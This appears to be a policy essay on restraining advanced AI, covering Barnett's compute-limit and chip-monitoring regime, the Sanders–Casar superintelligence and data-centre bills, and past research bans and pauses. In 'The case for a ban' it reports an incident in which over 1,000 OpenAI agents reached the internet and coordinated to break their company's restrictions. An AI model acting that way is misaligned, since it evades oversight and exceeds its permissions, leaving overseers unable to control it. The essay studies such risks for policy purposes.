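| Halt to data-centre building | New sites and upgrades | Training on chips already in place, and building in other countries | Existing chips do more as methods improve |

A ban on superintelligence targets the outcome that people fear, but a regulator can test a model's abilities only after the model exists. Although training compute is a cruder guide to danger, a regulator can use it to step in before a large run starts, because the developer has to arrange the chips and electricity well in advance.

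To slow the leading AI companies, a government would have to restrict research itself. If it only stopped researchers from publishing their methods, smaller companies and other countries would fall behind for a while, but the leading companies would keep improving their models in private.

### Barnett's regime

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided that they had to. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, which published the 2013 study of policy-makers. His regime builds on an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, and works like this:

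1. Governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of training compute.
2. They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where equipment checks that nobody tampers with the chips or uses them for prohibited training.
3. They track the production of new chips, so that these go only to monitored sites.
4. They restrict research that would defeat the limit, such as work on more capable general-purpose AI or on spreading one training run across many sites.
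5. They let other countries verify all of this, so that each can be confident that its rivals are complying.

Enforcing the compute limit requires knowing where the chips are. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones and depend on a handful of suppliers. Most of the world's existing AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled chips leave no formal records, and a government that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

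Good monitoring would distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing much else about what the chips are doing. The technology still consists of prototypes and demonstrations. If rival states did not trust it, they could demand to see everything that runs on each other's chips. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips stayed off. Disconnecting them would also end their useful work, so a ban would be much less disruptive if governments developed reliable monitoring first.

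Research is harder to inspect than hardware. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can push the field forward, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But even states without such a project would have to convince their rivals that their military sites weren't hiding one. Barnett cites a precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites.

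### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterward. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines. A company that deleted a model could not prove to a foreign government that no copy survived, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

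He therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. He means a model that could, as it is or after modification, cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to develop another that could. He does not think existing models meet this definition, so his regime would let people keep using them. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor how people used AI, even on small clusters, and he thinks this could be prohibitively difficult.

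Models that can help develop dangerous successors may arrive before the dangerous models themselves. Limits on human researchers would achieve little if anyone with a copy of such a model could use it in place of a research team. AI systems are completing a rapidly growing share of Anthropic's research with little supervision, which suggests that this point could be close.

Barnett ranks fifteen possible setbacks by how easily governments could reverse them.

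| Reversibility | Setbacks |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new approaches to AI, including gains from running models for longer; development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of AI that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or new production; training across many sites; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
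| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The ranking is one researcher's judgement, but the pattern is plausible because a government can reverse its policy on inspections, while nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. A slow takeoff would give voters many elections to correct the political setbacks, but would also give researchers decades to find better algorithms. Barnett may also be too optimistic about the influence of AI companies, which could be much harder to reverse after 20 years of growing profits.

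### How long a compute limit would last

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today. If better methods cut that requirement by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

10^26 / g^t.

If training methods become three times more efficient each year, a model that first took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^26 / 3^10, or about 1.7 × 10^21, ten years later. One good AI chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do that in about seven weeks. The original training run would have taken 10,000 such chips more than nine months.

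A threefold yearly efficiency gain is the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which run up to 60-fold. The table adds an invented case in which research limits hold the gain to 1.2-fold. Its last column assumes that the largest unmonitored cluster can perform a run of 10^23 operations.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after 5 years | After 10 years | Years until an unmonitored cluster is enough |
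|---|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^8 | 1.7 |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 6.3 |
| 1.2-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 38 |

A 60-fold annual gain cannot continue for ten years, because the required computation would fall to 1.7 × 10^8 operations, which a phone can do in under a second. But even two years at that rate would make the limit in this example ineffective.

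A ban lasting decades would therefore have to tighten continually or slow research as well. At a threefold yearly gain, the limit and the size of cluster exempt from monitoring would both have to fall tenfold about every two years. Inspectors would start with a few giant data centres, then move on to universities and hospitals, and eventually to people with a powerful computer at home. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

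Those limits would have to be strict. For the limit in the example to last 30 years without tightening, methods could improve by no more than about 26 per cent a year, compared with at least 200 per cent now. The compute limit would itself slow the search for better methods if that search requires large experiments.

### Restraint as a cause of slow takeoff

If a compute limit stays fixed while methods improve, AI continues to advance, but more slowly. Cheaper chips and higher spending would no longer increase the effective compute of the largest training runs, so only better algorithms could do so. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would take 21 years to grow ten-billion-fold, compared with ten on the present trend. If research limits also held efficiency gains to 26 per cent a year, the same growth would take a century.

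Governments could in this way cause the decades-long takeoff that technical obstacles alone probably would not. But a single government could also end it quickly by lifting the limit. If methods had tripled in efficiency every year for ten years by then, developers could get about 59,000 times more out of the same number of operations. AI would improve suddenly after years of slow change, perhaps just after voters had concluded that it was under control. Raising the limit in small steps, with a safety review before each one, would reduce this danger.

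A ban also has to take effect before superintelligence arrives if it is to give a government more time. If superintelligence is three years away, a government that takes eight years to respond to a problem would have to pass the ban unusually quickly, or prepare for it before most people thought it necessary.

Barnett recommends that governments begin this kind of preparation now by locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, funding better monitoring, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities, and exchanging information with rivals. These steps would not halt AI development. They would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down or require certain safety methods, so people who oppose a ban could still support most of them.

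### The American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. They had changed its definition of superintelligence since announcing the bill three weeks earlier. The first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI too (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The bill as introduced covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

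The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend heavily on the president, who could shorten it by approving weak rules within months or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

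After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions.

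People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these to the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

Like Barnett's regime, the bill limits compute and aims for an international ban. But the sponsors' summary does not mention gathering chips in monitored sites or restricting research on better methods. If better methods cut the compute a model needs by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below the bill's threshold in about two years. The new department would have to keep revising its rules to cover such models.

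Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including high-density sites that use more than 20 megawatts. Before the moratorium could end, Congress would have to pass laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, prevented job losses from AI, and shared the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and local communities could reject them. The moratorium would continue until a law expressly ended it, so a deadlocked Congress would leave it in place indefinitely.

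The March bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, which at present would probably mean almost every country. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a much milder proposal from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the energy secretary set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

### After the November elections

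When Sanders and Casar introduced the superintelligence bill, the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) noted that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November. They plan many bills on AI and data centres for January 2027, when the new Congress meets, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of* (2026). Any bill the old Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so Sanders and his allies will have to reintroduce theirs.

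Sanders has since repeated his call to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But a guardrail can be as mild as a reporting rule, so the poll shows little about support for a ban. Revell notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) that President Trump can also veto any federal bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

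The data-centre moratorium has more support, especially outside Washington. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that voters in ten states considered 41 ballot measures on data centres and backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one. According to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026), 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor support bans or moratoriums. A similar moratorium bill is likely to return in Congress, but an analyst Edwards interviewed thought its prospects were unclear.

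Many of these voters worried about electricity prices, water and noise. A town that rejects a data centre protects its own residents, but the developer can build elsewhere. Local bans may raise costs and cause delays, but they would slow AI development substantially only if enough places adopted them at once.

### The case for a ban

Much of the argument comes from Barnett's ranking, because if the worst mistakes are almost impossible to reverse, governments should restrain AI before anyone makes them. He adds that nobody can currently identify the point of no return in advance, since researchers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do or measure how dangerous it is. Waiting for clear evidence could therefore mean waiting too long. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not settle how early, since the same reasoning could have justified a ban ten years ago.

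The sponsors also argue that the companies are losing control of their own systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident revealed in July 2026, in which over 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The sponsors point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and say the bill would hold them to those promises.

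Opponents can reply that the right response to the incident is better security and testing, which a company can improve without stopping all advanced work. That reply is convincing only if safeguards can keep up with capabilities, and some people who work on advanced AI doubt that they can. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

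A ban could also give governments time to build the tax systems, payment schemes and international agreements that a world with superintelligence would need. A moratorium may be enough for this purpose. Those measures are meant to deal with upheaval, and a permanent ban would prevent whatever part of it superintelligence would have caused.

### Objections and replies

ITIF (2026), the think tank that favours faster innovation, opposes the bill because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. It regards those benefits as already tangible and many of the worst risks as speculative. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. People could still use smaller systems to study proteins or read scans. They would lose any discoveries that only a larger, more general system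 could make, and nobody knows how much those would amount to.

A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a one-year delay means losing one year of advanced AI's benefits, while a catastrophe would destroy N years of them. The delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1/N. That threshold is 2.5 percentage points for someone who counts only the next 40 years, and 0.1 percentage points for someone who counts the next 1,000. Both thresholds are lower if the catastrophe also kills people or destroys what they already have. A permanent ban is harder to justify because it gives up the benefits of superintelligence every year. Its supporters have to believe that superintelligence will never become safe enough, or that weaker AI can provide most of the same benefits.

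ITIF's other main objection is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Barnett accepts much of this. He thinks a state that slowed down alone would risk falling behind, so his regime depends on mutual inspection. The March bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as supporting a slowdown if other countries slowed down too. Sanders and Casar would instead pause American development immediately and negotiate afterwards. At current growth rates, the United States would forgo a tenfold increase in effective compute during a one-year pause, although export controls could slow China as well.

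A domestic pause might make an American offer to China more credible, but it would give away something that negotiators could have traded. The United States would probably do better to prepare the domestic rules and bring them into force when rivals accept inspections. China would still need a lasting reason to comply, as any member of a benefit-sharing deal would. Trump has shown little interest in such an agreement. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race that America was winning.

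The concentration of state power is a more difficult problem. Under Barnett's regime, governments would know where all large clusters were, decide who could train a model, and question researchers about their work. A government could use those powers against its critics or exempt its own military. Barnett notes that states may not want their military data centres tracked. He also thinks enforcement might in extreme cases require military force against another country's AI project, which could start a war between nuclear powers.

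He would reply that waiting makes the necessary controls more intrusive. Governments can now concentrate on a small number of large sites. Once small clusters can train or run a dangerous model, governments will have to monitor far more people or give up on control. This is a persuasive argument for acting early, but the powers could still be misused. Courts, published inspection reports and a fixed date for renewing the law could help prevent that, as could a rule that the state's own laboratories face the same limits as private ones.

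Vague definitions would make abuse easier. AI systems already outperform people at some tasks and fail at others, so whether one exceeds human performance in "most domains" depends on how a regulator divides up the domains and whether it compares the system with an average person or the best expert. A ban on any system that can deceive people could cover ordinary chatbots. Because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, cautious researchers would avoid a lot of lawful research, including safety research that builds deceptive models to study them.

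A compute threshold is much clearer, and the bill uses one for the pause. It could still cover a large but harmless model or miss a small dangerous one. One solution is to require a review of every project above the threshold and have the reviewers judge the danger. That would give officials more discretion, making the rules less arbitrary but also less predictable.

### Building support on anger over lost jobs

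Supporters of a ban could try to recruit people who have lost work to AI, or expect to. Barnett notes that job losses could offset the public support for continued development that useful AI products would otherwise create. The March bill's opening findings already pair quotes from business leaders who predict enormous job losses with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The potential coalition is large, because more people have to worry about their own jobs than are ever likely to study AI risk.

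However, a ban on training more powerful models would do little for many of these workers. Barnett's regime would let companies keep using existing AI, and they could go on replacing staff with it for years. Voters who supported the ban to protect their jobs might abandon it when the layoffs continued. They might also demand a ban on using AI at work, which would give up far more of AI's economic benefits and do less about superintelligence. Because companies adopt AI slowly, anger over layoffs could also peak after a dangerous model already existed.

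A minimum income would probably weaken this support. Suppose 25 per cent of voters want a ban because they fear a catastrophe, and another 30 per cent want one only because of jobs. Together they form a majority of 55 per cent. If a minimum income satisfied half of the second group, support would fall to 40 per cent. A minimum income would also help to meet one of the March bill's conditions for ending the moratorium, since it would share some of AI's wealth with the public.

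If the payment comes from a public fund that owns AI shares, recipients have a financial reason to oppose a ban. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November elections, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) connects this loss to the new political landscape. Voters who depended on those shares for income might have been less enthusiastic about the election result. A payment funded by a general consumption tax would create a weaker conflict of interest.

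A secure income would not remove all of the anger, because many people also want a job. Some workers would probably still support a ban.

Withholding a minimum income to keep people angry enough to support a ban would still be wrong. It would certainly hurt workers for a political gain that might not come, and the resulting coalition could collapse as soon as the economy improved. Supporters of a ban would do better to persuade people that superintelligence is dangerous even if everyone has an income.

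## What earlier research bans and pauses achieved

Scientists and governments have paused or restricted dangerous research before, with mixed results. Pauses on work that researchers badly wanted to do ended within about three years. Restrictions that lasted for decades mostly covered things that few people wanted or that had good replacements. Even then, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history despite the treaty banning such weapons.

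### Gene splicing, 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The bacteria belonged to a species that also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to halt two kinds of experiment with this "recombinant DNA". One kind put resistance genes into bacteria that lacked them, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The other joined animal virus genes to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

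Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that everyone complied with the request for a pause, although nobody could enforce it and many scientists protested. The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those rules in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of laboratory security (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*). Some work also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law on the subject, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money.

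The dangers turned out to be small. By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the proposed treaty on which Barnett's regime builds, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept limits on their own research. Asilomar is good evidence that they may accept a short pause, but Berg himself doubted that the method would work for later disputes. In 1974 the people raising the alarm were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments, and they settled the matter before any organised opposition formed. He thought economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreement would prevent such an early settlement elsewhere. No company had yet been built on gene splicing in 1974, whereas AI companies already have investors to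 satisfy.

### Experiments on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. About 40 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This "gain-of-function" pause stopped about 20 projects, but the NIH later let about half continue. It ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the government set up a special review for such proposals. By 2019 officials had approved new versions of the ferret experiments.

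The rule had no known violations, because the government that set it also controlled the funding. But the rule did not bind private laboratories or other countries.

In 2025 President Trump ordered another halt. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) then banned federal funding for seven categories of dangerous experiment. Scientists must certify in writing whether their work could fall into one of these categories. A review board may audit up to a quarter of the certificates in which scientists report no danger, and scientists who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work; such a ban would take an act of Congress.

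The definitions in the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research are causing problems. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects have been halted since 2025. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

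Better evidence may not settle the argument. Two founding members of the government's biosecurity advisory board write in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that well-informed people often could not agree about these experiments, because weighing risks against benefits depends on values. The United States is still rewriting its rules twelve years after the first funding pause.

### Human cloning and edited babies

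After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning people. They never agreed on a binding worldwide treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, and the United States still has no federal ban. Even so, there has been no confirmed human clone in nearly 30 years. Technical difficulty is probably not the whole reason, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. There is also little demand for human cloning, since infertile couples have other treatments.

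Gene editing is more tempting because parents might want to spare their children a disease. *Trust in Science* describes how biologists followed the Asilomar pattern with the editing tool CRISPR: informal talks, a published call for a ban, and then a conference. Participants at the December 2015 conference concluded that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the technique was safe and had broad public support.

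In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos anyway, to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born in 2019. He had used forged ethics papers, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans had not made them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and China later made the practice a crime.

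The ban on pregnancies from edited embryos survived the breach. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited such pregnancies and that none expressly allowed them. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment, although American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to develop embryo editing. The breach did relatively little damage because it affected three children and its effects could not spread by themselves, whereas a similar breach with superintelligence might leave nobody able to punish those responsible.

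### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It had 187 member states by 2024, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). It has no inspectors and relies mainly on national laws and on yearly reports in which states describe their own activities.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's sponsors, but it expanded its own weapons programme from the early 1970s, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992, after defectors had described it.

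In terms of the earlier model of a state deciding whether to cheat, the Soviet Union could work on biological weapons for more than ten years before other states could be sure it was cheating. The equipment that makes vaccines can also make these weapons, so satellite photographs are weak evidence of cheating. Governments negotiated a draft inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose company secrets without catching states that cheated.

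The Biological Weapons Convention helped make these weapons disreputable, and few states are thought to have them now. States with nuclear weapons gave up little by joining, since they had another way to deter their enemies. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed.

### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first stopped nuclear testing by informal agreement in November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within about ten weeks set off dozens of bombs, including the most powerful ever exploded. It had clearly prepared during the pause, and an AI company could likewise design larger models while it waited for a moratorium to end.

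The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has lasted much longer. It bans nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. More than 120 states have joined. Members did not need inspectors, because a test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive dust that other countries can collect. None of the three original members has tested in the atmosphere since. France and China did not join, and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The only well-known breaches were leaks of radioactive material from underground tests.

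The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout. Tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the northern atmosphere by the mid-1960s, and the amount then fell steadily. But the treaty barely slowed the development of weapons. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after signing it. A limit on training compute could likewise do little to slow AI development if companies shifted from large training runs to better algorithms, which are harder for outsiders to see.

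### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted products but not chemical research. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. All 198 parties have cut production, by about 99 per cent in total. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, ozone was expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

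Manufacturers could sell substitutes, sometimes at a better profit. Poorer countries received ten extra years and money to pay for the change, while countries that stayed out faced trade limits. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell back by 2019 after the authorities there acted.

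*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI project, treats the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. The comparison works best for monitoring and for payments to poorer members. It works poorly for what countries give up by complying, because refrigerators keep food cold with substitute gases, while a country that gave up superintelligence could not get the same benefits another way.

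### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of dangerous "mirror bacteria" before anyone is able to make them, which is closer to what a ban on superintelligence would do. Many molecules in living cells could exist in left- and right-handed forms, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria might not recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

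In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) points out that several of the leading scientists who now oppose making them once pursued that goal. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the warning in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. A UN scientific advisory board has since called for agreed "red lines" and a global forum to discuss them, United Nations University reports. The American funding policy of July 2026 also covers creating mirror organisms. But no government had banned the research by law as of September, according to Huxiu.

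There should be time before scientists can make a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it will take ten to 30 years. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. Cuéllar and colleagues think that $500 million to $1 billion might be enough to speed up the work. Either sum is small for a government and very small compared with current spending on AI.

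Giving up mirror bacteria also sacrifices very little. Their main use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicines, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without the bacteria. A government could therefore fund work on the molecules and ban the bacteria. AI's benefits are harder to separate from its dangers, because the abilities that would let a system discover drugs could also let it design weapons.

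It is hard to decide where research on mirror life should stop. Many scientists regard a mirror ribosome, a working copy of the structure that builds proteins in cells, as the crucial step towards a mirror organism, but others want one as a research tool. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist Sebastian Oehm argues for a line well short of a living cell, so that going slightly past it would not be a disaster. The article also quotes David Perrin, a biochemist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, because some antibiotics would still work and animals have shown strong immune responses to short mirror proteins. Nobody can check whether a whole mirror organism would be as easy to fight without making one.

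Work on mirror life may not have stopped everywhere. BBC Science Focus found no group known to be working on mirror organisms, although the EU, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and they expect few reliable early warning signs. They also advise the United States to commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. This is sensible because mirror life would endanger its maker as much as anyone else. Few American politicians would accept the same advice about AI as long as they believed that China could use a lead to dominate them.

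The campaign has won the support of leading scientists and a major funder in under two years, but it has not yet been seriously tested because nobody is able to break the ban.

### Why some restrictions lasted

| Restriction | Who accepted it | Means of checking | Duration | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists worldwide | Peer pressure | 7 months, followed by rules | None |
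| Funding for some virus experiments | US government | Control of grants | 38 months | None |
| Human cloning | Dozens of countries, separately | National laws | Nearly 30 years so far | None confirmed |
| Babies from edited embryos | 75 countries by 2020, separately | National laws | Over a decade so far | One scientist, three children |
| Biological weapons | 187 states by 2024 | States' own reports | Since 1975 | Soviet programme, among others |
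| Nuclear tests above ground | Over 120 states | Air samples, satellites | Since 1963 | Leaks from underground tests |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 198 parties | Air samples, trade data | Since 1989 | Illegal CFC-11 in the 2010s |
| Mirror bacteria | Leading scientists, US research agencies | Grant certificates | Since 2024 | None known |

A small expert community makes a pause easy to start, as Berg's letter did, but the same experts can end it when they want to get back to work. Over decades the number of people able to break a ban also tends to grow. Suppose each group with the necessary skills has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others. The probability that nobody does so is

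0.999^(number of groups × years).

If each group able to break a ban has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year, independently of the others, a ban covering ten groups has a 74 per cent chance of lasting 30 years without a breach. With 100 groups, the chance is 5 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is invented, but He Jiankui's experiment illustrates the problem. Once thousands of laboratories could edit an embryo, the ban could last only as long as even the least scrupulous of them obeyed it.

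Weak demand and good substitutes better explain restraint that lasted decades. Almost nobody wanted a human clone, and countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere could still test underground. The visibility of violations also seems to matter. The Soviet Union joined both the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the 1975 Biological Weapons Convention, and it feared the United States throughout. It kept to the test ban, which other countries could monitor from outside, but broke the bioweapons ban, which they could not. However, the test ban also required it to give up less, so visibility may not fully explain the difference.

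Shared fear helps governments reach agreements. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and public alarm about fallout helped bring about the test ban, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 added urgency to the talks on CFCs. Fear is less useful for keeping an agreement, because a frightened government may want the forbidden weapon for itself.

### Grace's argument

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people greatly overestimate how hard it is to hold a technology back. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that seem to have substantial economic value but have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the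 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

She also argues that restraint does not always need a treaty. Countries have largely avoided genetically modifying people without any explicit agreement, although she thinks it would make them more competitive. She argues that if a superintelligent system would probably destroy whoever switched it on, building one is a mistake, and people need only understand this to stop.

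The obvious reply is that none of these technologies offered an advantage like AI's. A country that edited its embryos would wait 20 years for the first adults, and the politicians who took the risk would have retired by then. Strep A kills mostly poor people, who cannot pay much for a vaccine. AI can bring in revenue within months, and it could improve a country's economy, weapons and research at the same time. Nuclear weapons are the best comparison for strategic value, and nine countries have them. Grace includes nuclear and biological weapons in her list, but concedes that these weapons may not be very useful.

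Her list refutes the idea that a profitable technology must always advance at full speed. It is weaker evidence that one can be stopped completely, because many of her examples are delays. Nuclear power still spread to more than 30 countries, and farmers now grow genetically modified crops on a vast scale. The record may also be biased in both directions, because quietly abandoned projects and successful secret programmes both leave few traces. Restraint could therefore be more or less common than it looks.

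Her point about self-interest is the most persuasive, but it applies only to AI that its makers expect to lose control of. A company that thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of staying in control may still go ahead, especially if it expects a less careful rival to do so. Models just below the dangerous level would also be extremely useful, so developers would have a reason to keep getting closer to that level, even though nobody knows where it is.

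### How AI scores

The table scores AI alongside the three restrictions most useful for comparison. The scores are rough judgements, where 2 means that the condition clearly favours restraint and 0 means that it is largely absent.

| Condition | Nuclear tests above ground | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people or firms able to do it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
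| Weak demand | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Good substitutes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Visible violations | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared fear | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 |

AI scores 1 for having few developers because only a few companies can train the leading models, although thousands of people know the methods. It scores 0 for weak demand. Existing models and specialised tools could provide many of the medical and commercial benefits of more advanced AI, but they would not reassure a government that feared a rival's superintelligence. Large training runs are visible for now because they need enormous data centres. Most Americans want safety guardrails, but their president describes AI as a race.

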